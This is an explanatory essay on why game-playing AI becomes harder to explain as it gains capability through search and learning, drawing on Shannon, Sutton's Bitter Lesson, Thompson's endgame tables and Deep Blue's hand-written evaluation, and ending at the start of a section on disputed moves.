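# Interpretability when capability comes from scale and search: the evidence from game-playing AI

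## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Interpretability is the study of how a trained artificial intelligence system arrives at its outputs. Some of its clearest evidence comes from programs that play games. The early programs followed rules that people had written, often with help from strong players. Later programs searched enormous numbers of positions, and after those, neural networks learned by playing. At each step the developers supplied less of their own understanding of the game, and the programs still got stronger. This raises the question of whether the gap between what a system can do and what its developers can explain has to keep growing.

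Designer knowledge is what developers know about the task itself and write into the system, such as the fact that a rook is worth more than a bishop. It does not include what they know about training methods or fast hardware. The explanation gap is the difference between what a system can do and what its developers can explain about how it does it.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) considered chess an ideal starting problem, partly because its moves and goal are sharply defined and the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Chess also suits research on explanation because players already have words for what happens on the board, such as "king safety" and "pawn structure". Researchers can turn these words into quantities and compare a machine against them. For example, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), which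 studies when a program should step in to help a chess player, found that a weak enemy king was strongly associated with interventions for low-skill players but not for high-skill players, perhaps because the better players already knew how to finish the attack. Even with this vocabulary, the machines are hard to follow. *Chessformer* (2026), which presents a new chess network, describes modern engines as decisively superhuman and opaque even to experts.

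### Scoring a position and looking ahead

A chess program needs a way to tell good positions from bad ones. An evaluation function does this by giving a position a number, without looking further ahead. Shannon wrote one out as an illustration. It counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. It then subtracts the same sum for the opponent. Suppose White has an extra rook, Black has an extra bishop, and White also has two more doubled pawns and five fewer legal moves. The score is 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, a slight edge for White. That line of arithmetic is the whole explanation for the score, but it is a crude one. Shannon called the smaller coefficients rough estimates and suspected that one could find a counterexample to any chess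 principle.

Some games have a rule for evaluating positions that is perfect and short enough to memorise. In Nim, players take turns to remove matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11) are lost. Shannon doubted that chess would ever have such a rule.

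Programs therefore also look ahead. Game-tree search works through possible moves and replies to choose the move with the best outcome. Without it, the evaluation function would count White as a queen ahead in the middle of a queen exchange, just before Black recaptures. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation function scores the nine final positions. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. The worst results after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that guarantees +1. This method is called minimax because one side minimises the score and the other maximises it, and it works the same way at any depth.

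However, the number of positions grows quickly with search depth. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking two moves ahead for each side gives 30⁴, or 810,000, final positions. Shannon estimated 10¹²⁰ variations for a whole game. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Programs therefore have to stop partway and score the positions they have reached. The full reason for a move then consists of a readable scoring formula and a comparison of positions that, after a few moves, are too numerous for a person to read.

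### Networks, activations and ratings

A neural network can replace the formula. Its simplest ancestor, the perceptron of the 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs one if the total passes a threshold and zero otherwise. Shannon's function is also a weighted sum, but Shannon chose the weights and knew what every input meant. In a modern network the units are arranged in layers, each layer takes the outputs of earlier ones as its inputs, and a training procedure adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the results improve. The numbers the network computes while it processes a position are called activations. They change with every position, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A developer can print all of these numbers, but they don't come with labels such as "king safety".

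A program can also combine learning and search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, Go and shogi, uses a neural network to guide its search.

Playing strength is measured on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. A player who is D points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 64 per cent for a lead of 100 points, 76 per cent for 200 and 91 per cent for 400. Only differences between ratings matter, and only within the same pool of players. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) listed Magnus Carlsen as the top human player in December 2026, with 2804 points. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gave the engine Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on the list for one chess variant and 3829 on the list for another. Nobody doubts that Stockfish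 is stronger than Carlsen, but subtracting his rating from either figure would give a number with no clear meaning, because the ratings come from different pools.

### What Sutton claimed

The best-known account of why developers gave up on readable formulas is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, which leaves adding human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. This helps for a while, but then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from someone who has scaled up search or learning instead. Sutton's first example is the 1997 defeat of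 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue, which relied on massive search and dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. He describes the same pattern in Go some twenty years later, and similar ones in speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's claim is about what produces capability. When he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and urges researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them, he is advising them on what to build in, though the passage could be read as a claim about understanding. He does not discuss whether people could find out what a system had learned by studying it after training. Some sceptics hold that the Bitter Lesson counts against interpretability research, a view that *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* discusses. Reaching that view from Sutton's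 essay requires assuming that people cannot extract knowledge from a system if nobody wrote it in, and Sutton does not argue for this.

Readers interpret even the claim about capability differently. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. The soft reading is enough to raise a worry about the explanation gap.

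### Four things a developer might explain

A developer who says they do not understand a system may mean that they cannot explain how it was made, what knowledge it holds, why it chose a particular move, or where it will fail. A developer who can explain one of these may still be unable to explain the others.

Developers usually understand best how the system was made. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that a few screens of code are enough to define and train a network that plays strong Go. People understand that code, teach it to students and adapt it to new problems. But they can know how to train a network without knowing why the training works. In grokking, for example, a network that has long seemed only to memorise its training data abruptly begins to handle new cases. One researcher discovered this effect after forgetting to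 stop a training run before a holiday, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance "learning opacity", and *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes it from the more familiar problem of explaining a network's predictions.

The finished network's knowledge is harder to state. Lillicrap and Kording treat this as a compression problem. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules, ranked by importance, will never lose. Nobody has such a list for Go. Instructional books exist, but any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. A network that plays well has to reflect that complexity, so they expect anyone following a short description of it to play badly.

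That standard is very high, since it requires a description good enough to replace the network. A developer might settle for much less, such as knowing that certain activations track king safety and affect the choice of move. Lillicrap and Kording accept that incomplete descriptions can help with prediction, and they do not rule out a full understanding one day.

They said that nobody could explain how a network chooses one Go move over another, except by pointing to the weights and the elementary operations. Those operations are the complete cause of the move, so it may seem odd that pointing to them is not enough. Philosophers of science have argued over a similar puzzle about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that is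 relevant to knowing the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of this. In an earlier book, Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if one could slow it down and examine each step.

Creel (2020) disagreed in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. One can always trace a program in principle, but tracing a long one could take more than a lifetime. A reader who finished might still not know how the steps worked together or how much each contributed. Shannon's nine positions are easy to follow, but an equally complete list of every multiplication behind one move of a Go network explains almost nothing.

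Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency: knowing which algorithm a system follows, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run, with its actual data and hardware. A system can be transparent in any one of these ways without the others. Creel adds that machine learning involves two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the training produces. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's observation, since developers can know every line of the training algorithm and still know very little about the algorithm it produces.

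Failures need separate treatment because a system can do very well on average and still have a serious fault. An Elo rating is a kind of average over many games, so it would barely reflect a mistake that occurs in one position out of a million. Testing can find such faults, but according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), standard evaluations cannot explain where they come from. Creel describes a case in which looking inside a system helped. Google researchers had an image-recognition network generate pictures of dumbbells, and the pictures came with arms attached. Perhaps none of its training images had shown a dumbbell without somebody lifting it. The network's correct answers alone would probably not have revealed this. But an explanation that captures only the general pattern can make matters worse. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* warns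 that simplified accounts leave out the rare cases, which are often where the risk lies.

### The argument and what would count against it

With these distinctions in place, the worry about game programs becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Capability has come from methods that need less designer knowledge.
2. Designer knowledge was what made earlier systems explainable.
3. No other source of explanation grows as fast as capability.

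Therefore the explanation gap widens.

This argument rests on a track record. Showing that the gap *has to* widen would require something closer to Humphreys's essential opacity, a reason why people could never catch up whatever methods they invented.

Sutton's history supports the premise about capability. A program would count against it if it overtook self-taught rivals because its developers had written more chess or Go knowledge into it. Rogers asks of the bitter lesson "whose knowledge is it?" The question matters because a system may contain little that its designers wrote and still depend on games or texts that other people produced. This borrowed material is not designer knowledge, so it doesn't count against the premise. It could still make a system easier to explain, since people have some chance of recognising what other people know.

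The claim that designer knowledge made earlier systems explainable seems obvious for Shannon's formula, but less so for the search that goes with it. The claim would be weaker if developers had filled a program with their own knowledge and still could not explain its moves, or if the old programs were clear for another reason, such as being small. Something like the first case happens outside games. Creel discusses climate models, in which people keep adding local fixes to make the parts work together, until it is no longer clear what algorithm the whole program follows.

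The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which compares two rates. A method that recovers knowledge from trained networks and keeps working as they get stronger would refute it. Explaining one network well would not, because the next may be a thousand times larger. Larger networks might even be easier to interpret. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) suggests that extra capacity may let models settle on simpler structure that they share with one another, though this is a conjecture. Methods that succeed on small networks but stall on big ones would suggest that larger networks are harder to interpret.

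The comparison is also difficult in practice because explanation, unlike capability in games, has no scale. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) offers a partial remedy for cases where a machine uses a concept that people lack. The method is to teach a person the concept, show them new positions, and count how often they correctly predict whether the concept applies. Where no one can check the answers directly, the test is whether the person's own Elo rating goes up. For single moves and for failures, the equivalent would be for the developers to write down what the system will play, or where it will lose, before it plays.

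## Chess endgame tables: perfect play without reasons

An endgame table lists the best achievable result, and often the best move, for every position with a given small set of pieces. Its developer supplies the rules of chess but no advice about how to play. The table contains no neural network and does not learn, yet it never loses a winning or drawn position it covers, or lets a win become a draw. When people cannot follow its play, the reason can't be unreadable weights or hidden errors.

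### Building a table backwards from checkmate

A search looks forward from the position on the board, whereas a table grows backwards from the end of the game. Ken Thompson, the Bell Laboratories engineer behind the Unix operating system, used this method for king and queen against king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, gives the steps as Thompson explained them. If White has the queen, they are:

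1. Generate every position with these pieces, and write a 0 on each one in which White has checkmated Black.
2. From each 0, take back one White move in every legal way. Write a 1 on the positions this produces, since White can mate in one from there.
3. From each 1, take back one Black move. Write a 2 on the resulting position only if all of Black's legal moves lead to positions that already have a number.
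4. Keep taking back White and Black moves in turn, with the next number each time, until no new numbers appear.

White needs only one winning move, while Black loses only if every available move loses. For example, in the simpler ending of king and queen against a bare king, suppose White's king is on g6, White's queen is on a7 and Black's king is on g8, with Black to move. Black can move only to h8, which allows the queen to mate on g7, or to f8, which allows it to mate on f7. Both moves lead to a 1, so the position gets a 2.

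The numbers are counts of half-moves. In Friedel's account, queen against rook has 1.9 million positions, and more than 1.7 million received a number. The highest was 61, so White needs at most 31 moves to win. Most positions without a number are draws, though Black wins a few. Other accounts give about four million positions, perhaps because they count each arrangement once for each side to move.

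To play, a program looks up the positions it can reach. It picks the move with the lowest number if it is winning and the highest if it is losing. It needs no evaluation function or further search. The program has all three of Creel's kinds of transparency, since anyone can learn the algorithm, read the code and follow a run, which is a few look-ups.

### "It's in the table"

Thompson demonstrated his table in Toronto in 1977, at a meeting of the International Federation for Information Processing. The International Masters Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the side with the queen against it. Masters can ordinarily win this ending against any human opponent. According to Michie and Johnston's *The Creative Computer* (1984), Berliner and Day tried many times and failed, although they could have won from every position they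 faced.

The defence looked bizarre to Berliner and Day. Players learn never to separate the king and rook, because the rook needs the king's protection from the queen, but the program separated them whenever that delayed defeat the longest. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind this but could not learn it from the program or from Thompson, and the answer was always "It's in the table."

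Thompson could explain completely how he had made the table. He could also correctly justify any single move by saying that no other move would delay the loss longer. But he could not state the knowledge in the table in any shorter form. Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, described the games in a 1977 report, which van Emden and Vellino quote in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. Michie wrote that the program had no "conceptual interface". It contained nothing like a theme or a goal, so a player could not learn from it that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge.

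Thompson's program played perfectly only in a narrow sense. Friedel reports that in drawn positions it would sometimes give up its extra material for nothing, because the game was still a draw. The table recorded the outcome of best play but not how hard a position would be for an opponent.

People could still learn to beat it. The American grandmaster Walter Browne failed in 1978 to win within fifty moves, the usual limit for making progress before the opponent can claim a draw. He prepared for a rematch and won the rook on move fifty, as Rubery recounts in *Mark Rubery Chess*. Friedel tells of a 14-year-old guest, Peter Leko, who failed against the computer one day, worked out the winning strategy in bed in the dark, and announced at breakfast that he had found it. He then proved it with flawless play. Humans could therefore understand the ending, but Thompson's method had produced the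 right moves without providing that understanding.

### Too little, too much and the human window

Michie and his co-author Rory Johnston based a general argument on the Toronto games. A table uses a lot of memory and very little processing. If a user asks why an answer is right, the table contains no reasoning to inspect. They called such a system too "shallow", meaning that it gives its users too little information.

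A look-ahead search doesn't solve this problem. It can print out every calculation that led to its move, but such a system is too "deep": the printout might contain a million positions, or a hundred million, and nobody could digest it. Michie and Johnston compared it to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where between 100 and 200 alarms went off within the first few minutes and the excess information led the operators to make more mistakes. Chess players have a milder version of this problem today. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the move sequences engines recommend often exceed the cognitive limits of most players.

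Michie and Johnston called the narrow band between the two extremes the human window. A program in this band needs only as much memory and calculation as a person has. They put human short-term memory at about seven items and mental speed at about eighteen elementary discriminations a second. A program inside the window therefore has to combine a moderate stock of familiar patterns with a little looking ahead, rather than depend on millions of stored cases or calculated continuations.

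Van Emden and Vellino restate the idea as two requirements, that people can understand the program and that they can carry it out themselves. A program that contains only the rules of chess and searches to the end of the game meets the first, since a person can check that it is correct, but nobody could do the search in their head. A printed table meets only the second, because anyone could look up a move, as in a telephone directory, without learning what it was for.

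They also describe programs that might meet both requirements. One kind uses rules that match a recognisable class of positions to a move. Another divides the ending into stages, each with its own goal, and searches only far enough to reach the next goal. A program of this second kind for queen against rook runs quickly on a cheap laptop.

Michie and Johnston treated a system's power as separate from its depth or shallowness, so on their account a strong system need not be opaque. They thought strong systems would become opaque because developers were trying to get the most out of the machine.

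### The case for letting machines be different

They opposed what they called the "technomorphic" view, which holds that a machine's way of playing chess or forecasting the weather inevitably differs from a person's, and should. On this view, computers and brains differ so much in how easily they store information and calculate that the best method for one will rarely be the best for the other. If the world champion Anatoly Karpov cannot hold a tree of a million positions in his head, a programmer has no reason to copy that defect. Sutton gave similar advice 35 years later.

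Michie and Johnston agreed that the technomorphic view was right about how to use a machine efficiently, but objected that somebody has to supervise the machine. They imagined an air traffic system that does the equivalent of separating its king and rook. Its supervisors would not know whether it had found an unusual solution or broken down, and asking it would only produce the same answer again. Michie and Johnston wanted decisions to be "not only scrutable but refutable". An officer who hears that twenty missiles are on their way should be able to ask what the warning is based on, and to reject the answer.

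Van Emden and Vellino's industrial example was a steel mill that the Dutch company Hoogovens automated in the 1970s. Output fell below that of plants with traditional controls. The operators did not understand the automatic system, so they tended to intervene when it was working well. By their account, the operators then learned to stand back, and failed to intervene when they should have. The case shows how badly supervision can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence about strategies too complex for people to grasp, because the new mill also enclosed the steel strip and the operators could not see what they were rolling. Better displays might have solved much of the problem.

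Michie and Johnston forecast that if designers carried on as they were, the machines of the 1990s would become unusable and uncontrollable. This did not happen. Computers became far more complicated, yet many more people used them. Michie and Johnston underestimated how much opacity people will put up with when the results are good, although they hint at it in their book when they observe that a manager whose scheduling program works well has little desire to find out how it works.

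### Writing the rules by hand

They proposed building programs out of human concepts from the start, because a friendlier interface alone would leave the underlying computation unchanged. Their model was the rule-based expert system, such as the medical program Mycin, which could explain how it had reached its conclusions. They accepted that such programs would perform worse, but thought the loss acceptable because computers were getting cheaper relative to human labor.

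Michie's doctoral student Timothy Niblett had already found this approach difficult. In *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (1982), he wanted rules that drew on chess masters' knowledge and that a computer could prove correct. He succeeded for king and pawn against king, but king and rook against king and knight was much harder, though it has just one more piece. Ivan Bratko had written rules for the side with the knight, found errors in them and written a second version, which Niblett showed was also wrong. Niblett concluded that any attempt to write correct rules for this ending led to a system that was hard to modify and "conceptually opaque".

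The rules for rook against knight consisted of chess knowledge in terms that players use, but the system was still opaque once it had enough rules to approach correct play. This counts somewhat against the premise that earlier systems were explainable because they used their designers' knowledge.

Niblett also found that even in simple endings, human play is almost always slower than it could be and often throws away the result. This suggests that textbook rules are so much easier to read and remember partly because they allow these errors. Some endings may have a short, readable and perfect set of rules, but we can't assume that all of them do.

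Cost will not push developers towards the human window either, because even the cheapest real computer has room for the whole queen-against-rook table. Van Emden and Vellino acknowledge this, although they argue that in an idealised market the cheapest program for this endgame would be of the intermediate kind, which balances memory against calculation.

### An expert with perfect answers to consult

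If people cannot easily write correct rules, they might learn from the correct answers. John Roycroft, a British specialist in chess endings, tried this with king and two bishops against king and knight. Thompson had built a table of about 250 million positions for this ending, and some wins take 66 moves.

Measuring what an expert learns in this way is difficult. Counting wins is crude, because a player may win but take far more moves than necessary. A finer measure is efficiency, the number of moves in the shortest possible win divided by the number the player takes. If a player takes 125 moves to win a position that can be won in 50, the efficiency is 40 per cent.

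Even a clear rise in efficiency would be hard to interpret with only one player. Anyone who studies an ending with a table also practises it, so practice alone could account for some of the improvement. Separating the table's effect from that of practice would require a second expert who practised for as long without the table.

Roycroft invented concepts to organise what he saw, including the "pseudo-fortress". A fortress is an arrangement that the weaker side can hold indefinitely, and a pseudo-fortress looks like one but eventually falls to correct play. He called another concept the "box", a word players already use for an area of the board that confines a king. The table holds only a result for each position, so it contains neither concept. Roycroft had to notice that certain positions belonged together and that this mattered for winning. He could then use the table to check whether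 a particular move had helped.

This suggests a division of labour in which people supply the ideas behind the machine's answers. The same method can fill in tables for other endings, but a person has to look for new concepts in each one. Correct answers can therefore accumulate much faster than explanations of them, as assumed in the argument about the explanation gap. Michie seems to have become more cautious about what explanation could achieve. The topics of a lecture by Michie (1989) included "machine strategies not necessarily explainable" and limits to the theories that people can construct.

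### What chess players learned from larger tables

Chess writers made better progress with a more modest aim than explaining whole tables. The English grandmaster John Nunn (1993) surveyed uses of the tables, including correcting published theory, checking endings from real games and looking for rules that hold widely but not always. Some simple positions could also be reduced to a form that a person might memorise. Positions of mutual zugzwang, in which whichever side has to move would be better off passing, were key to this work. They are rare, but they give a player definite positions to aim for or avoid. Between 1992 and 1995 Nunn also published three books that cover more than twenty types of ending.

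Such rules leave a lot out. When seven-piece tables became available, Nunn (2013) used them to check *Rook Endings*, a book by the Soviet grandmasters Levenfish and Smyslov. He found that counter-intuitive ideas were relatively common in positions with a rook and two pawns against a rook and pawn. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, also notes that correct endgame play sometimes looks highly "artificial".

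The tables have grown since Thompson took his to Toronto. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces, roughly a hundred million times as many as in his table. Looking at each for one second would take some 13 million years. The chess website Lichess now also offers a partial table for eight pieces, which takes up 63 tebibytes. According to Lichess' *Op1*, it covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. These are 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but about half of those that arise in real games. Lichess considers the full set out of reach for now, although a programmer on a chess forum has described a *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* whose largest files would be around five terabytes each.

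One position in the partial table comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Garry Kasparov. It took about thirty years to establish convincingly that only one move, bishop to h1, would have drawn. A lookup in the table confirms this instantly, but a player who wants to know why only that move works still has to study the position.

### Asking language models for the reasons

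Language models offer a new way to look for short descriptions of perfect play. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) gave a model the rules of a game and asked it to write out, without training data, every weight of a small neural network that would play it. The model succeeded with Nim, which has a short perfect rule, but had much more trouble with two of the easiest chess endings, in which a king and rook or a king and queen mate a bare king. Its networks found immediate checkmates in 84.9 and 100 per cent of cases, but their success rates in full play were 0.57 and 9.13 per cent.

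A network that contained the whole table, with one entry for every position, played both endings perfectly. So a network could hold the solution, but the model failed to derive a shorter version. Six more attempts, with models from three providers, followed the same pattern.

This does not prove that no short version exists. Beginners learn both of these mates from a few instructions, but they can also look a move or two ahead, which the networks could not do. Garrido Merchán combined the same hand-written evaluation with a search of two half-moves, and the combination beat the networks in every game. That fits Michie's idea of the human window, in which compact knowledge works because it is combined with a little calculation.

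*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) comes closer to the kind of answer Berliner and Day wanted, although it explains the choices of the engine Stockfish, not a table's. When Press and Golubev asked language models directly why one move was better than another, the models often picked out superficial details, such as a queen on a particular square. Their method, BinProp, has a model propose general features as short programs that return true or false. It keeps the features that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones, then selects those that best fit the move in question.

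Press and Golubev scored each feature by how well it separated good and bad continuations that the model had not seen. The average score for Anthropic's model Fable 5 rose from 3.1 to 29.6 per cent. Fifteen titled players preferred the BinProp explanation in 59.9 per cent of comparisons, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no preference. The score also measures only whether a feature goes with good positions, not whether it played any part in Stockfish's choice of move.

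They left forced mates out of their test because they considered the mating line itself the explanation. That is reasonable for a mate in three, but in queen against rook the line can be 31 moves long, and Berliner and Day could have read all of it without learning why the program kept separating its king and rook.

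## Deep Blue: hand-written knowledge and very large searches

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997. Thompson had given his tables only the rules of chess, but the Deep Blue team wrote down as much chess knowledge as they could fit onto a chip and added a very large search. If designer knowledge makes a system explainable, Deep Blue should be one of the most explainable strong programs ever built.

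Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), report in *Deep Blue* that they then considered the search good enough and spent most of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function. Most people remember the search, however, and IBM's company history page, also titled *Deep Blue*, credits "brute force computing power", much as Sutton did.

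### A search in three layers

The 1997 machine had 480 chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and 30 ordinary processors to direct them. One processor worked through the first few moves from the position on the board. It passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a few moves further and passed their results to the chips. The chips searched the last few moves and scored the final positions. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, gives the example of a search twelve half-moves deep, with four half-moves in each of these three stages. The chips did more than 99 per cent of the searching, although the software on the processors controlled about two thirds of the depth.

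Deep Blue searched an average of about 100 million positions a second when there were long sequences of forced moves, and close to 200 million in quieter play. During the match, it averaged 126 million in searches of more than a minute.

In three minutes, Deep Blue examined every line to a depth of about twelve half-moves and followed some forcing lines to about forty. A line could count as forcing if, for example, one reply was much better than all the others. Campbell and colleagues chose this design because strong players calculate well beyond the depth that any uniform search could reach, so even the search contained some knowledge of how people play.

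Deep Blue also used knowledge that its team had not written. Its opening book, mostly the work of the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin, covered only about 4,000 positions. Beyond those, it used a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games to give a bonus to moves that strong players had often made with success. It also had endgame tables, many of them Thompson's, but they played no critical part in the match.

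### Eight thousand patterns

Deep Blue scored a position by adding up the values of the position's features, as Shannon's formula did, but its chips recognised about 8,000 features. These ranged from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated arrangements of pawns around a king. The team created most of the features and set most of their values by hand.

In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu says the aim was to include every evaluation term in the chess books, then invent new ones to address every known weakness of computers. Hsu knew little about chess, so the title is only a slight exaggeration, and much of the chess knowledge came from other people. Murray Campbell, who did a lot of the work on the evaluation function, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that he had once been champion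 of Alberta. IBM also hired Benjamin to test the machine and improve its chess.

King safety shows how detailed the terms could be. Players usually castle early, which moves the king towards one side of the board and behind a row of pawns. Until a player had castled, the chip calculated three safety scores, one for castling on each side and one for staying in the centre. Each score took account of the attacking pieces, the soundness of the pawn shelter and the control of nearby squares. The chip then combined the scores, weighting them by how easy it was to castle and which destination was safest.

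### Rooks on files

Campbell and colleagues work through one table in full. A rook moves in straight lines, so it is usually most useful on a file, or column, where no pawns get in its way. The chip went through the board one file at a time and looked up a value for each side's rooks. Five facts about the file determined which entry it used:

| Fact about the file | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is there an enemy pawn on it? | 2 |
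| What stands in the rook's way? | 4 |
| Does the rook's own side have a pawn on it? | 2 |
| How many of that side's rooks are not behind their own pawns? | 3 (none, one or two) |
| How close is the file to the centre? | 4 |

That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, each with its own entry, in one table for White and another for Black. The four answers about obstruction describe how safely a rook could reach the last two ranks or, if there is an enemy pawn, how well the enemy protects it. The strongest case is "granite", the builders' word for a pawn that another pawn protects.

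Suppose White has one rook on the d-file, there are no pawns on the file, and the rook can safely reach Black's end of the board. The entry for this combination contains a base value, which is added to the overall score, and two multipliers for king safety, one for when the players have castled on the same side and one for when they have castled on opposite sides. As an invented example, if a pawn is worth 100 points, the base value might be 20 points and the relevant multiplier 1.5. The rook then adds 20 points to the score. If the file is next to the black king, 20 × 1.5 = 30 points also go into the king-safety calculation.

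The chip then scaled the king-safety score by the amount of material on the board. The score could keep its full value while most of the pieces remained, but fell almost to zero in an endgame. This encouraged Deep Blue to exchange pieces when its own king was less safe than its opponent's. A chess player can follow each step of this reasoning and disagree with it.

### The file that stayed closed

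Another rule covered rooks behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn. The capture would take the pawn off its file and open the file for the rooks, so Deep Blue treated the pawn as semi-transparent and gave the rooks about half the value of an unblocked file. Campbell and colleagues considered this rule critically important in game 2.

Hsu explained where the rule came from in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). Benjamin played against the machine every day and took back moves until he found the ones that exposed its weaknesses. Beginners' books advise players to put their rooks on an open file, but the opponent can often exchange them there, which removes the advantage. Benjamin pointed out that it was sometimes better to keep the file closed, line up pieces behind the pawn, and open it at the best moment. Hsu had rarely seen chess players discuss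 this idea. The team added a bonus for it to the hardware.

The moves of game 2, listed in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, fit the idea closely. On move 19 Deep Blue, playing White, advanced a pawn to a4, where it could capture Kasparov's pawn on b5. By move 25 both white rooks stood behind the a4 pawn. Without the extra rule, the table would have counted neither rook, because both were behind their own pawn. Deep Blue waited until move 36 to make the capture. Five moves later it had a rook on a8, at the far end of the file, and Kasparov resigned on move 45.

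Few explanations of machine play are better than this one, because the developers could name the idea, the person it came from, the rule that expressed it and the game in which it mattered. Their claim that the rule was critical is still a judgment, since they do not report replaying the game with the rule switched off to see whether the machine would have lined up its rooks anyway. The summary of grandmaster games had also given the advance to a4 a bonus of nine points, so human practice helped to set up the plan.

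### Setting the weights

The team found it much harder to decide how much each pattern should be worth. The evaluation function had 8,150 adjustable values, too many to set independently, so a separate program set related values together at the start of each search, based on the position on the board. This program was too slow to run again during the search, so some values could be out of date after a major change such as an exchange of queens. The developers knew when to expect this weakness.

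The Deep Blue team also built tools to check their own work. One tool adjusted selected weights in small steps to see whether they would settle on a value. If a weight did not settle, the feature probably needed more context to be useful, and somebody examined it by hand. Rooks on files was one of these features in the 1996 machine. Hsu recalled that the usual term for open files gave almost no signal when the team compared it with grandmasters' moves. It also mattered whether a rook could get into the enemy position, which the obstruction field in the 1997 table describes.

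Another tool, which learned from experts' preferences between moves, showed that the hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering a king were systematically too low. The team raised them before the match, and Campbell and colleagues cite some evidence that this improved play.

Hsu remembered a worse result, possibly of the same change. Shortly before the match, the team raised all the king-safety terms, based on the results of a tuning process. The hardware could represent only a limited range of values, so the score reached its maximum once a king was in enough danger, and the machine could not distinguish a very bad position from an extremely bad one. Hsu linked this to an odd decision in game 1 involving the pawns in front of the kings. The team understood king safety and had chosen the numbers themselves, but they did not foresee the effect of raising them all together.

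Automatically tuned knowledge was sometimes still readable. When a program adjusted some of the tables in Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, Campbell looked at the resulting curves and recognised rules of thumb that chess players already used but nobody on the team had put in. For example, the value of advancing a pawn rose more steeply near the centre of the board. A person who knew chess could recover such rules from the numbers, at least in an evaluation function with only about a hundred main parameters.

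### Twenty-three billion positions

At 126 million positions a second, a three-minute search visits about 22.7 billion positions. Hsu, using a faster average speed, estimates close to 40 billion. A person who read one position a second without sleeping would need about 720 years to get through the 22.7 billion positions searched for one move. That is more than 200 times as long as the largest printout Michie and Johnston had imagined.

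Leaving out the irrelevant parts of a search does not make it short enough to read. Much of a search consists of showing that bad moves fail, and one good reply is enough to show that. A program can skip the other replies, a method called alpha-beta pruning, but it still has to check every possible response to the good one. According to Hsu, pruning lets a program look roughly twice as far ahead if it examines the best moves first. A search of twelve half-moves then takes about as much work as an unpruned search of six. With 30 legal moves in each position, that is 30⁶, or 729 million final positions. This is close to the shortest complete argument for a move that such a search can produce, and reading it at one position per second would take 23 years.

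People can read only a summary of the search, which gives the moves the program expects and the score of the position they lead to. They could break that score down into named patterns. But the summary does not include the reasons for rejecting other moves, which a puzzled opponent often wants to know.

The team also could not count on seeing the same search twice. Dividing a game tree among hundreds of processors is difficult because, as Campbell explained in the Computer History Museum interview, processors work efficiently only if they share what they have already found about the position. Small differences in timing could change which processor received which job, so the search was non-deterministic. Campbell and colleagues did not consider this a major concern, although it made debugging much more difficult. In Creel's terms, the team knew the algorithm and the code but did not have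 full transparency about a particular run.

### The disputed moves

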